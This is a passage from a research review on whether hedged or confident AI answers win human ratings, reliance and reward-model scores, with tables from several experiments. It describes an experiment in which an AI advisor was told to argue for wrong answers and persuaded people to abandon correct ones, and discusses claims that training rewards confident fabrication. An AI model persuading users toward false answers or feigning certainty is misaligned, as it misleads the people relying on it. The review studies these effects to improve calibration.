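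The 0.14 gain for sure advisors who were right was also not statistically significant, and the 81% threshold depends heavily on it. If the true gain is zero, sounding sure never helps under full feedback, however likely the answer is to be right. In the first experiment by the same researchers, the gain was 0.33 and the loss 0.61, which puts the threshold at 65%. The experiments therefore support the claim that revealing errors makes it better to hedge doubtful answers, but they don't establish how doubtful an answer must be before hedging is better.

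The 37% line depends on the 0.34 but not on the 0.14, because an answer that is certain to be wrong never receives the 0.14. The reported test statistic for the 0.34 gap implies a 95% range of roughly 0.10 to 0.58. With the loss held at 0.59, the line could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

The results are also harder to apply to AI answers because the advisors stated their confidence as a percentage, rather than in phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". The 65-point gap between the sure and unsure advisors is probably larger than the gap between an unhedged and a hedged AI answer. Sah and colleagues warn that the effects may vary between cultures, which differ in how people express and interpret confidence. Companies that hire raters in several countries could find that they penalize the same hedge differently.

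The formula concerns ratings. A similar calculation for influence would favor confidence more, because advisors who sounded sure and were shown to be wrong lost credibility but no measurable influence. An AI company that measured success by how often users adopted its AI's answers would therefore have less reason to make the AI hedge than one that asked users afterward what they thought of the answers.

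### Four predictions for rated AI answers

Taken together, the experiments on human advisors lead to four predictions that researchers can test by showing people AI answers.

#### First-person hedges lose when correctness is hidden

A researcher can take one AI answer, write a second version that begins "I'm not sure, but", and show each version to different raters who have no reference answer. The experiments on advisors predict that raters will score the hedged version lower, whether or not the answer is right.

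The gap of 0.34 points was about half a standard deviation, but it came from a large difference in expressed confidence. A study would need roughly 250 raters for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap half that size. A smaller study that found no gap would be weak evidence against the prediction.

Hedging should lower ratings most among raters who don't know the subject. *Own and others' confidence in social information use* (2026) reports two experiments in which people saw others' estimates with no information about their accuracy. Other people's confidence had the strongest influence on participants who were unsure of their own estimates. The effect of hedging should be smaller among reflective people, whom Palmeira and Heath found to be wary of high confidence. A study that recorded raters' own answers and their reflectiveness could test both predictions. If hedging lowered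 ratings as much among experts who knew the answer as among novices, the confidence heuristic would be a poor explanation, because the experts would not need a shortcut. They might instead dislike the extra words.

#### The loss shrinks or reverses when errors are shown

Telling some raters the correct answer should change their ratings. They should rate the hedged version of a right answer only slightly below the unhedged one. They should rate the hedged version of a wrong answer higher, because only that version included a warning that the answer might be wrong.

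According to the formula, if 80% of the answers are right, the average advantage of the flat versions should fall steadily from 0.34 points when nobody sees the correct answers to about zero when everybody does. If only half are right, the hedged versions should be about 0.23 points ahead when everybody sees the correct answers. The size of these figures is unreliable for the reasons above, but their direction is a fair test.

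The prediction would fail if raters scored every wrong answer equally low, whether or not the system had warned the reader that it might be wrong. Revealing the truth to raters would then remove the penalty for hedging without creating a reward. To create one, developers would need scoring rules that penalize confident wrong answers more than admissions of doubt.

#### The form of the hedge matters

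In the advisor experiments, saying "I'm not sure" hurt advisors, while giving probabilities or ranges did no harm or helped. In the later studies by Gaertig and Simmons, adding a confidence interval had a small benefit that did not depend on whether people had seen the advisor's past performance. This suggests that numerical hedges should work whether or not errors are visible.

Moore and Bazerman therefore advise leaders to be open about uncertainty and to sound confident that they have judged it correctly. Their example is Jeff Bezos, who sounded sure of the odds when he told early investors in Amazon that there was a 70% chance they would lose all their money.

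A test for AI answers would compare several wordings of the same uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but", "probably", "there is a 70% chance that" and a range, on forecasts and on factual questions with well-known answers. On forecasts, the percentage and the range should do about as well as a flat answer or better. They should do worse on the factual questions, because readers expect a competent source to know the answer. The result for "probably" is the hardest to predict, since it was the one exception in the sports studies. If raters rated all four wordings equally far below a flat answer, they would be reacting to uncertainty itself, and the distinction between unsure advisors and uncertain advice would not apply to AI answers.

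#### Side-by-side comparison pushes models toward greater confidence

Moore's advisors expressed increasing confidence when buyers could compare four of them, but not when each buyer faced only one. This result and the arithmetic of the two rain forecasters both suggest that raters who choose between two answers should favor confident wording more strongly than raters who score each answer alone. A model trained on those choices should therefore end up sounding more confident than one trained on the separate scores.

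The prediction allows for bias in single ratings, because the advisors paired with one customer were overconfident too. A proper test would use the same answers in both formats, train a reward model on each set of judgments, and compare how much each model penalizes hedging.

The push toward confidence could be weaker when the two answers contradict each other. The rater can then tell that at least one is wrong, and a rater who checks will sometimes find that the confident answer is wrong. A rater who sees "1869" beside "I'm not sure, but I think 1869" has no such reason to check. The push should therefore be strongest in pairs that agree. If it is just as strong in pairs that disagree, raters are not using the contradiction as a reason to check.

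## Experiments in which people judge or use AI answers

Researchers can test three of the four predictions by showing people AI answers and recording how they respond. Testing the fourth, about training on side-by-side choices, requires preference data. Some experiments have recorded how people rate AI answers, and others how much people rely on them. With human advisors, a confident tone seemed to affect reliance more than ratings, so the two kinds of evidence are best considered separately.

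*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment, compared first-person hedges with impersonal ones. A first-person hedge made people less confident in an AI system and less likely to agree with its answers. An impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but" had a similar but weaker effect. This fits the finding that people accept "it is uncertain" more readily than "I am uncertain" from human speakers. The later experiments mostly conveyed doubt in other ways, such as confidence labels, percentages and refusals, so they are better evidence about the drawbacks of expressing doubt than about the effect of the word "I".

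### Ratings of answers with confidence labels

The largest of the later experiments measured ratings. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question. The question was how to care for a snake plant, how fast a pushed block accelerates, or what dose of a blood-pressure drug is usual. Some participants saw a correct answer and others an incorrect one, such as advice to water the plant every day or to take five times the normal dose. The answer appeared in one of six designs:

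- no indicator
- a label under the answer giving high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- source icons plus a sentence of high confidence ("Plant experts agree on this approach") or a warning that few sources gave the same instructions

Participants rated the answer and the chatbot from 1 to 5. They then learned whether the answer was right, and rated their trust and overall impression again.

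Before they learned this, people rated an answer's accuracy at 3.77 when they saw a high-confidence indicator and 3.62 when they saw a low-confidence one. The same participants rated correct answers at 3.77 and incorrect ones at 3.62. The indicator, which the researchers had assigned regardless of the truth, therefore affected accuracy ratings as much as whether the answer was correct. Its effect was about the same for right and wrong answers.

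The table gives effect sizes, meaning the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Groups compared | What they rated | Effect size before the truth was known | Effect size afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| High- and low-confidence indicators | Accuracy | 0.17 | Not asked |
| Correct and incorrect answers | Accuracy | 0.16 | Not asked |
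| Correct and incorrect answers | Trust | 0.08 | 1.94 |
| Correct and incorrect answers | Overall impression | 0.12 | 2.40 |
| Confidence labels and percentages | Trust | 0.13 | No significant difference |

The direction of the effect supports the prediction that doubt counts against an answer when nobody can see whether it is right. But the effect is only about a third as large as in the weight-guessing experiment by Sah and colleagues, where sure and unsure human advisors differed by half a standard deviation. The confidence percentages (85% and 30%) were nearly as far apart as those advisors' (95% and 30%). Warren and colleagues suggest that the effects may have been small partly because participants had nothing to decide and so had little reason to attend to the indicator. A study would need about 540 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, so smaller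 studies could easily miss it.

The comparison also doesn't show whether low-confidence indicators lowered ratings or high-confidence ones raised them. No design's average rating differed significantly from that of answers with no indicator, but each average combines high- and low-confidence versions, whose effects could cancel out.

#### After people learned the truth

Learning whether the answer was right affected trust far more than any indicator did. Trust rose by 0.45 points when the answer proved right and fell by 1.42 when it proved wrong, and the differences between the six designs disappeared. Because this result also combines the high- and low-confidence versions, it can't show whether a low-confidence label reduced the loss of trust after a wrong answer.

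In a separate analysis, trust fell further on average after high-confidence indicators (0.57 points) than after low-confidence ones (0.41), and the gap was larger when the answer was wrong. The reported test statistics imply a gap of roughly 0.2 points for wrong answers and only about 0.05 for right ones. If high-confidence answers started ahead in trust by about 0.15 points, as they did in perceived accuracy, the extra loss would have left wrong high-confidence answers about as trusted as wrong low-confidence ones.

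As predicted, the penalty for doubt probably disappeared once errors were revealed, but hedging a wrong answer brought little or no benefit. In the weight-guessing experiment, unsure human advisors did much better than sure ones when both were wrong. However, they had warned their listeners five times, while the participants judging AI answers saw only one answer.

Most users do not get such clear feedback on the answers they receive. Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American users of AI chatbots. About 95% said they checked answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did.

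#### Labels, percentages and sentences

Percentages did no harm in the advisor experiments, but here they received the lowest initial trust ratings of the six designs, significantly below plain labels and source icons. One reason may be that the questions had known answers, and listeners expect a competent source to be sure of those. Another may be that a chatbot reporting 30% confidence in its answer is telling the reader that the answer is probably wrong, a much stronger warning than a 57% chance that a team will win. The differences were small, and the gap in perceived accuracy between high and low confidence was similar for labels, bubbles, percentages and sentences, so the form of the indicator seems to have affected ratings less than the level of confidence it showed. None of the designs included a first-person hedge, so the experiment can't show whether "I'm not sure" is especially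 damaging.

Readers also disagree about what a confidence figure means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, who described a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean the system had already checked its work, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings within one interview. Even a perfectly calibrated 85% would mislead readers who think it means the system has checked its answer.

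### Ratings of refusals

An AI system can express doubt by declining to answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 Americans each rated responses to 18 general-knowledge questions. For some participants, the system answered every question and was wrong half the time. For others, it refused two or four questions and got half of the rest wrong. The refusals were worded "I'm unable to answer that question" or nearly the same, and in some conditions they included a reason, such as having found conflicting information.

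Participants rated wrong answers about 0.8 points less accurate than right ones on a five-point scale, so they often had some idea that an answer was wrong. They were still more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals. Based on the reported averages, that difference in satisfaction was roughly one and a half points, twice the difference between right and wrong answers. Unexplained refusals scored about 1.2, close to the bottom of the scale. A system rewarded for satisfaction alone would therefore do better to guess than to abstain, even if its guess were certain to be wrong.

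When the system refused twice, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When it refused four times, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was not significant. Satisfaction with explained refusals was still well below satisfaction with wrong answers.

Participants rated the answers of the system that sometimes refused no more accurate than those of the system that never refused. Palmeira and Heath had found that human advisors seemed more expert when their confidence varied, so a system that sometimes refuses might likewise seem to answer only when it has good grounds. But participants had little reason to think so in this experiment, because half of the answers it did give were still wrong.

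Dislike of refusals is not quite the same as the confidence heuristic, because someone who gets no answer may be annoyed without thinking any less of the system's knowledge. Participants' overall evaluations of the systems did not differ significantly between conditions. However, people who scored high on need for cognitive closure (a preference for definite answers over ambiguity) rated the system that never refused 0.41 points above those that did. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Raters with this trait would be a poor choice for judging hedged answers.

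### Following an AI that keeps making mistakes

An answer does harm or good mainly when someone acts on it, which ratings don't measure. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest AI equivalent of a judge–advisor study. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability and said how sure they were. For example, they had to work out when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-10 size (day 9). They then discussed five of the questions with an AI advisor and answered them again.

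The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements. Over the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time (a "helpful" advisor), half the time ("mixed") or never ("unhelpful"). In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. The table shows how often participants then ended up with the AI's answer, depending on whether they had learned the right answer after each earlier conversation.

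| Experiment and final question | Accuracy feedback? | Helpful AI | Mixed AI | Unhelpful AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the one they were least sure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: the one they were least sure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: the right answer they were surest of | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: the right answer they were surest of | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: one they were fairly sure of | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

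With feedback, people followed the helpful AI much more than the unhelpful one. Without feedback, they followed both about equally (38% and 48%, not a significant difference). In Experiment 2, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times.

Participants could partly tell when the AI was wrong. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, participants without feedback who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. But after rejecting a wrong answer, they did not trust the AI any less on the next question. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants learned without feedback which human advisors were accurate, by noticing who agreed with them when they felt sure. Jones and colleagues removed that clue. The AI agreed with each participant on exactly two of the first four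 questions, and participants had been confidently wrong about half of them.

Feedback did not always protect people either, because a good record could lead them to trust the AI when it was wrong. In Experiment 3, the AI's final argument was always for a wrong answer, so the 67% were people who had the right answer until a previously reliable AI persuaded them to change it.

#### What this adds to the second prediction

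These experiments vary how accurate the AI is but not how sure it sounds. They support one condition of the prediction that hedging helps when errors are shown, namely that people must see errors before they can hold them against a source. They do not test whether an AI that hedged its wrong answers would keep more influence than one that sounded certain. A fuller test would vary accuracy and expressed confidence independently, as the weight-guessing experiment did, and let participants talk to the AI.

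One comparison in Experiment 3 bears on tone. About half of the participants had no conversation and saw only a bare hint from an "experimental AI assistant". The hint presented the AI's assigned answer as correct even when it was wrong, as it always was on the final question. Although the hint was unhedged, it persuaded only 17% of participants on that question, compared with 42% for conversations. Most of the AI's influence therefore came from its arguments and explanations, at least among people who were already 95% sure of another answer. Thomas and McFadyen had expected confidence to matter most when people can't share their reasons, and a chatbot can produce reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

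#### Human and AI advisors compared

In Experiment 4, some people received advice from another participant instead of the AI. Across all conversations, the AI persuaded people 83% of the time, while human advisors did so 65% of the time. When the advisor disagreed with the participant in the first conversation, before any advisor had a track record, the rates were 83% for the AI and 50% for human advisors. A helpful record made the AI more persuasive on the last question (90%, compared with 55% for a mixed record) but made little difference for human advisors (51% and 45%).

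Participants were not told whether their advisor was a human or an AI, but 94% of those talking to the AI guessed correctly. The AI's messages were also about four times as long as the humans', so its advantage may come from fuller arguments as well as from any extra trust in machines. Either way, experiments with human advisors may understate how far people initially follow an AI and how much its record matters once they can see it.

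Conversations also made people more confident. In Experiment 1, participants' average confidence on the final question rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Marcoccia and colleagues (July 2026) similarly report that AI advice reduces how often people answer "I don't know". Using an AI that rarely expresses doubt may make people less likely to express their own.

### How the value of a hedge depends on where it falls

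A hedge should reduce people's reliance on wrong answers without changing their reliance on right ones. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether hedges do this, using recorded games in which a person and an AI assembled a puzzle together. The person could see the target pattern but not the pieces, and the AI could see the 24 pieces but not the pattern. So the person might ask for "the pink spiral piece" when two pieces fitted that description, and the AI, a GPT-4.1 model, had to pick one.

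The AI usually placed a piece and confirmed it in a short message, often repeating the person's own vague words. In the games used for the study, it picked the intended piece only 36% of the time. The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 people in the UK, who took the human player's role. They rated how likely each move was to be right and how confident the AI sounded. They then chose whether to accept the move, undo it, ask the AI to explain, or give a clearer instruction.

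Each participant saw one of five versions of the same moves. The table's last column shows an estimate of how often people would make the right choice, by accepting a right move or declining a wrong one, if 36% of moves were right.

| What participants saw | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Right choices per 100 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 86 | 79% | 78% | 43 |
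| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 86 | 79% | 57% | 56 |
| Description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 59 | 74% | 36% | 67 |
| Description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 57 | 60% | 50% | 54 |
| Original message, with the board visible | 83 | 65% | 30% | 68 |

When people saw only the AI's original message, they accepted right and wrong moves equally often. Adding a precise description of the chosen piece reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points without affecting acceptance of right ones, even though the AI sounded just as confident. The description let people compare the piece with the one they had asked for, so they no longer had to rely on the AI's tone. This change had the fewest side effects of any made to the AI's messages.

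#### Hedges placed by the researchers

In the third version, the researchers added a hedge to about half of the moves they knew were wrong and to no others. People accepted 59% of these moves when they came with only a description, and 34% when they also came with a hedge. Acceptance of right moves fell from 79% to 74%, which could have been chance. People given these messages did about as well as people who could see the board.

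No working system can place hedges this way, because an AI that knew which of its moves were wrong could make different ones. The result shows the most that hedges could achieve if they were always in the right place.

#### Hedges placed from the AI's own uncertainty

For a version that a real system could use, the researchers asked the model for its probability that each piece was the intended one. They then measured how spread out those probabilities were, using the entropy

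H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the probability given to each piece. Entropy is zero when the model puts all its belief on one piece and rises as the belief spreads. The researchers added a hedge whenever H exceeded 1.34, which is about the value for a model evenly divided between four pieces. They chose this threshold so that hedges would appear about as often as errors did across the full set of recorded games.

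It put 42 hedges on the moves in the study, 29 on wrong moves and 13 on right ones. That is a precision of 69%, but about 64% of the AI's moves were wrong, so placing the hedges at random would have been almost as precise.

| Moves | Accepted without any hedges in the conversation | Accepted in the version with the AI's own hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and hedged | 57% | 41% |
| Right, but hedged | 87% | 49% |
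| Wrong, and not hedged | 56% | 62% |
| Right, and not hedged | 69% | 72% |

Hedging a wrong move cut its acceptance by 16 points, which was not statistically significant. Hedging a right move cut its acceptance by 38 points, but the size of this effect is uncertain because the figure rests on only 13 moves. People also accepted slightly more of the wrong moves that had no hedge, perhaps because the lack of a hedge reassured them, though this too could be chance.

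These figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate hedging must be to help. If q is the chance that a hedged answer is wrong, the hedge improves people's choices when the errors it prevents outnumber the right answers it makes them reject:

q × 16 > (1 − q) × 38

This requires q to be above 0.70. The AI's hedges, at 0.69, were close to that threshold, which is why they did no good overall. If the drop is 25 points, as it was with the researchers' own hedges, instead of 16, the threshold is 0.60. This calculation treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it might with a drug dose, the threshold falls from 0.70 to about 0.32, and a hedge is worth adding to many answers that are probably right.

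#### Why the AI hedged in the wrong places

A model can hedge well only if its uncertainty rises when it is about to be wrong. Poelitz and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's uncertainty rose when instructions were vague. But when they filled the board with pieces resembling the target, its error rate rose from 19% to 50% while its uncertainty barely changed. It tended to favor a single look-alike over the right piece, with nearly the same confidence.

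They also tested GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For all three models, a randomly chosen wrong move had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one 55% to 66% of the time, where 50% is chance. The models also rarely expressed doubt unprompted. When given an instruction, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification 3.5% of the time and GPT-5 16.7%.

This study supports the prediction that a hedge lowers reliance when people can't see whether an answer is correct, since participants relied less on hedged moves whether they were right or wrong. It also adds a condition that the advisor experiments did not test, because most of them assigned confidence to a whole advisor rather than to particular answers. However, participants said what they would do about recorded games, and the AI was wrong far more often than people expect a chatbot to be. With a better AI, misplaced hedges would fall on right answers more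 often.

### Hedges in different languages

Whether a hedge affects reliance also depends on how ordinary it sounds. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave bilingual speakers hard geography questions in English and in another language. Participants saw the question and the opening words of an AI's response, such as "I think it's", but not the answer. Based on this wording alone, they chose whether to rely on the response or look up the answer themselves.

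Rathi and colleagues found that people relied on AI responses at high rates in every language tested, but the same speakers were more likely to rely on a hedged response in Japanese than on its English translation. Japanese speakers commonly use phrases like "I think" and "maybe", so the phrases are weaker evidence of doubt. They also found that language models often hedge in Japanese. When they prompted GPT-4o to express its certainty, most of its Japanese responses contained weak expressions of certainty, while 80% of its Mandarin responses contained strong ones.

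More hedging therefore does not make Japanese users safer, because they discount the hedges. This supports the prediction that the form of a hedge matters, and extends it to custom as well as wording. If every answer contains the same hedge, readers can't use it to identify the less reliable answers. Companies also can't expect a hedge that works in English to have the same effect in translation.

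Rathi and colleagues report that people tend to rely on plain responses more than on those with phrases like "I'm certain". An AI answer can therefore sound confident without any such phrase.

### Ratings and reliance in the same experiment

The puzzle study recorded both ratings and reliance for the same moves, which avoids the difficulty of comparing studies with very different tasks. When a misplaced hedge fell on a right move, people's estimate of the chance that it was right dropped from 82 to 59 out of 100. Acceptance fell from 87% to 49%, even though people still thought the move more likely right than wrong. Hedges that the researchers placed on wrong moves lowered the estimate by 17 points and acceptance by 25 percentage points.

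Some of this difference comes from how the effects were measured. A rating can fall slightly, but a person either accepts a move or doesn't, so a modest loss of belief can change many decisions. For example, someone who wants to be 70% sure before accepting will accept at 82% and decline at 59%. Doubt can therefore affect people's decisions much more than their ratings, as the weight-guessing experiment also suggested.

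People's ratings of an advisor can also differ from how often it persuades them. In Experiment 2 by Jones and colleagues, participants received no feedback. Afterward, they rated how often their advisor had said something incorrect on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave the helpful AI 3.0 and the unhelpful one 4.0, so they had some sense of which was worse, yet the two had persuaded them about equally often (90% and 89% of the time). Sah and colleagues found a similar difference when participants could buy feedback on human advisors.

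A developer who relied only on users' ratings could conclude that users had noticed a system was unreliable, even though they kept following its advice. A developer who measured only how often users adopted the advice would give a high score to a system that led people to abandon correct answers.

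## Hedging in preference data and reward models

In the experiments so far, researchers chose which answers to hedge. Preference data show how raters responded to hedges that AI systems produced unprompted, so they reflect raters' influence on training more closely than any experiment does.

But as the two answers about South Africa's president showed, a record doesn't include the rater's reason. A rater who passes over a hedged answer may dislike the hedge or just want a more exact answer.

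Ghafouri and colleagues add that when both answers have strengths and weaknesses, raters judge by whichever quality stands out. They also recommend giving raters an "unsure" option and tracking how often they use it, because forced guesses look the same in the data as firm preferences.

### How often raters chose hedged text

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, published the first evidence from preference data that raters disfavor uncertain text. They searched four datasets that the open-source project OpenAssistant had used to train a reward model. Two came from OpenAI, one of answers based on web searches and one of summaries. The third was Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" set. The fourth was synthetic, so human raters did not make all of the choices.

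To learn what hedges look like, the researchers asked nine language models multiple-choice questions with 49 prompts, most of which asked for an expression of certainty or doubt. They read the answers and wrote text-matching rules for 105 hedges and 76 expressions of certainty, such as "I'm certain". They revised the rules until more than 90% of the matches they checked by hand were correct. Rules based on multiple-choice answers may miss hedges in a summary or a chat.

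Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected, a small but statistically significant difference. Raters chose about 47% of hedged texts and about 48% of texts that expressed certainty. In direct comparisons, they picked hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts that expressed certainty. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than in favor of certainty.

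Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) had found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that raters noticed fewer factual errors in more assertive answers.

Zhou and colleagues decided in advance what to look for. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead found the differences between answers automatically. They converted both answers in a pair into lists of numbers representing their meaning and subtracted one list from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe each difference using a few of 32 recurring features. A language model put each feature into words, and the researchers estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

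Five of the features they found concern directness or doubt:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
| Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 | 24% |
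| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |
| PRISM (values and contentious topics) | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 | 12% |

A change of −14 points means that an uncertain or deflecting answer would win about 43 comparisons in 100 against an equally long answer without that feature. This penalty is larger than the one Zhou and colleagues found, but the feature combines expressing doubt with avoiding the question. Nahar and colleagues found that people are very dissatisfied with refusals, so deflection may explain much of the penalty. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems, so their results mostly concern advice and opinion. On contentious topics, the PRISM raters marked down definitive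 opinions.

### The claim that raters punish honest uncertainty

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that raters penalize answers that admit uncertainty or say "I don't know", and that training therefore produces models that fabricate confidently. The essay presents no preference data of its own, and its sources give this claim little support.

DeVilling says that raters often choose a confident but slightly wrong answer over an accurate hedged one, and cites a 2020 study by Stiennon and colleagues. That study asked people to compare summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, and did not compare hedged answers with confident ones. DeVilling also says that rewarding "I don't know" makes models more truthful but seemingly less helpful, and cites a 2021 report by Evans and colleagues. That report proposes standards for truthful AI and does not include a training experiment.

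The 2022 InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues, which the essay cites for its account of the training method, describes the opposite problem, in which the model sometimes hedged on simple questions that had a clear answer. The researchers suspected that this was partly because OpenAI had told its raters to reward humility about what can be known. Raters' treatment of hedges therefore depends partly on their instructions, which may be one reason the datasets disagree. The evidence supports a modest penalty for hedging in some datasets, but not a general rule.

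### How much of the penalty hedged answers deserve

Raters might choose hedged answers less often because those answers are worse. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how often hedged answers are in fact worse. They gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version with a key detail missing. For example, one question asked which tribe Geronimo led, and its incomplete version replaced his name with "this chief". They did not ask the models to say how sure they were.

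Across both versions of the questions, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. The reported rates imply that on complete questions only, hedged answers were wrong about 64% of the time and unhedged ones about 35%. A hedge therefore indicates a higher risk of error, but it is an unreliable warning because 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge.

These rates show how a rater with no bias might behave. Suppose two answers contradict each other, exactly one is right, and only one is hedged. In the study, 11.1% of right answers and 24.7% of wrong ones contained a hedge. If the models hedge independently, the odds that the unhedged answer is the right one are

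(0.247 × 0.889) / (0.111 × 0.753) ≈ 2.6 to 1

or about 72%. A rater who can't check the facts should always pick the unhedged answer. Even a rater who checked everything would pick the hedged one only 28 times in 100. Compared with this, the 47 wins in 100 that Zhou and colleagues found are a mild penalty. Many of the pairs in their datasets had no plainly right answer, and older models wrote them, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But raw counts like these can't establish that raters are biased.

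Even if hedged answers are wrong more often, the hedges themselves can help readers, as Zhou and colleagues showed with a game. Participants saw hard questions about capital cities, answered by a fictional AI called Marvin. They could rely on Marvin's answer, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or look the answer up for no points. If people rely on flat answers and look up hedged ones, the four possible answers have these values:

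| | Flat answer | Hedged answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | 0 |
| Wrong | −1 | 0 |

A hedge loses the reader a point when the answer is right and saves one when it is wrong. When Marvin hedged only its wrong answers, participants made the right decision 97% of the time. In another version, Marvin was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds. Participants made the right decision in 76% of those rounds and in only 86% of the remaining 30, although Marvin's hedges were accurate again. A rater who scores a hedged wrong answer below a confident wrong one therefore penalizes the more useful answer.

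To measure the undeserved part of the penalty for hedging, researchers need to keep the content fixed, as the advisor experiments did. If they add the same hedge to right and wrong answers, any difference in scores between the hedged and unhedged versions must come from the wording. Analysts of raw preference data can adjust only for differences they have measured, such as length in the analysis by Movva and colleagues.

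A test that varies the hedging in an answer while keeping its content fixed shows whether a reward model penalizes hedging where the penalty isn't deserved. It doesn't show where the penalty came from, since the model may have learned it from hedged answers that were in fact worse.

### Reward models shown the same answer with and without doubt

Zhou and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on OpenAssistant's reward model, using questions about capital cities and 30 common phrasings. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedges −1.86. Under the standard formula for turning scores into choices, a gap of 5.9 points means the plain statement would be preferred to the hedge more than 99% of the time. The raters' choices in the training data were far less one-sided.

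The reward model gave lower scores to "I'm certain" as well as to hedges, but people in a version of the Marvin game without feedback relied on expressions of certainty about as often as on plain statements, roughly 90% of the time. They relied on hedged statements about 10% of the time.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested confidence scores instead of phrases. They took nearly 3,000 pairs of answers, each with a better and a worse answer, from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. To each answer they added a line giving a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The table shows results for two reward models and for Tulu 2, a language model that was trained directly on preference pairs and can also be used to score answers.

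| How often the model scored… | ArmoRM | Llama-3 reward model | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the better answer above the worse one, with no confidence shown | 92% | 83% | 75% |
| the better answer higher with high confidence than with low | 97% | 97% | 60% |
| the worse answer higher with high confidence than with low | 87% | 94% | 59% |
| the worse answer with high confidence above the better one with low | 59% | 52% | 36% |

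High confidence helped both good and bad answers, though it should have hurt the bad ones. In the two reward models, this effect canceled out most of their ability to pick the better answer. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally contain no such confidence scores, so raters can't have taught the models this preference directly. The models must have generalized from other text, in which a confidence of 2 out of 10 usually goes with a bad answer.

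#### Five reward models and one hedge

Fein and colleagues did the most thorough test of an ordinary verbal hedge. They compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…" on about 27,000 multiple-choice questions covering math, general knowledge and reasoning. They argue that a reward model able to answer the questions should rank the four possible answers in this order:

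1. right and direct
2. right and hedged
3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and direct

The values in the Marvin game lead to the same order, except that the two hedged answers tie.

Three of the five reward models came from the Skywork family, including one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The other two were a model from the Allen Institute for AI and the older OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested. The table shows how much less often each model picked the right answer over a wrong one when only the right answer was hedged. The last two columns cover only math, where random guessing would score 50%.

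| Reward model | Drop in accuracy (points) | Drop after correction (points) | Hedged right answer beat flat wrong one, math | Same, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 9.4 | −3.6 | 32% | 51% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 25% | 59% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 47% | 78% |
| Allen Institute | 22.6 | 0.5 | 35% | 68% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B (leaderboard leader) | 27.1 | 0.8 | 27% | 68% |

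The average drop was 22.6 points. The OpenAssistant model had the smallest drop, probably because it could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. When both answers were wrong, it scored the one stated flatly higher 61% to 73% of the time, depending on the subject. That preference is much weaker than its scores for capital cities implied, so the size of the penalty depends heavily on the wording and the question.

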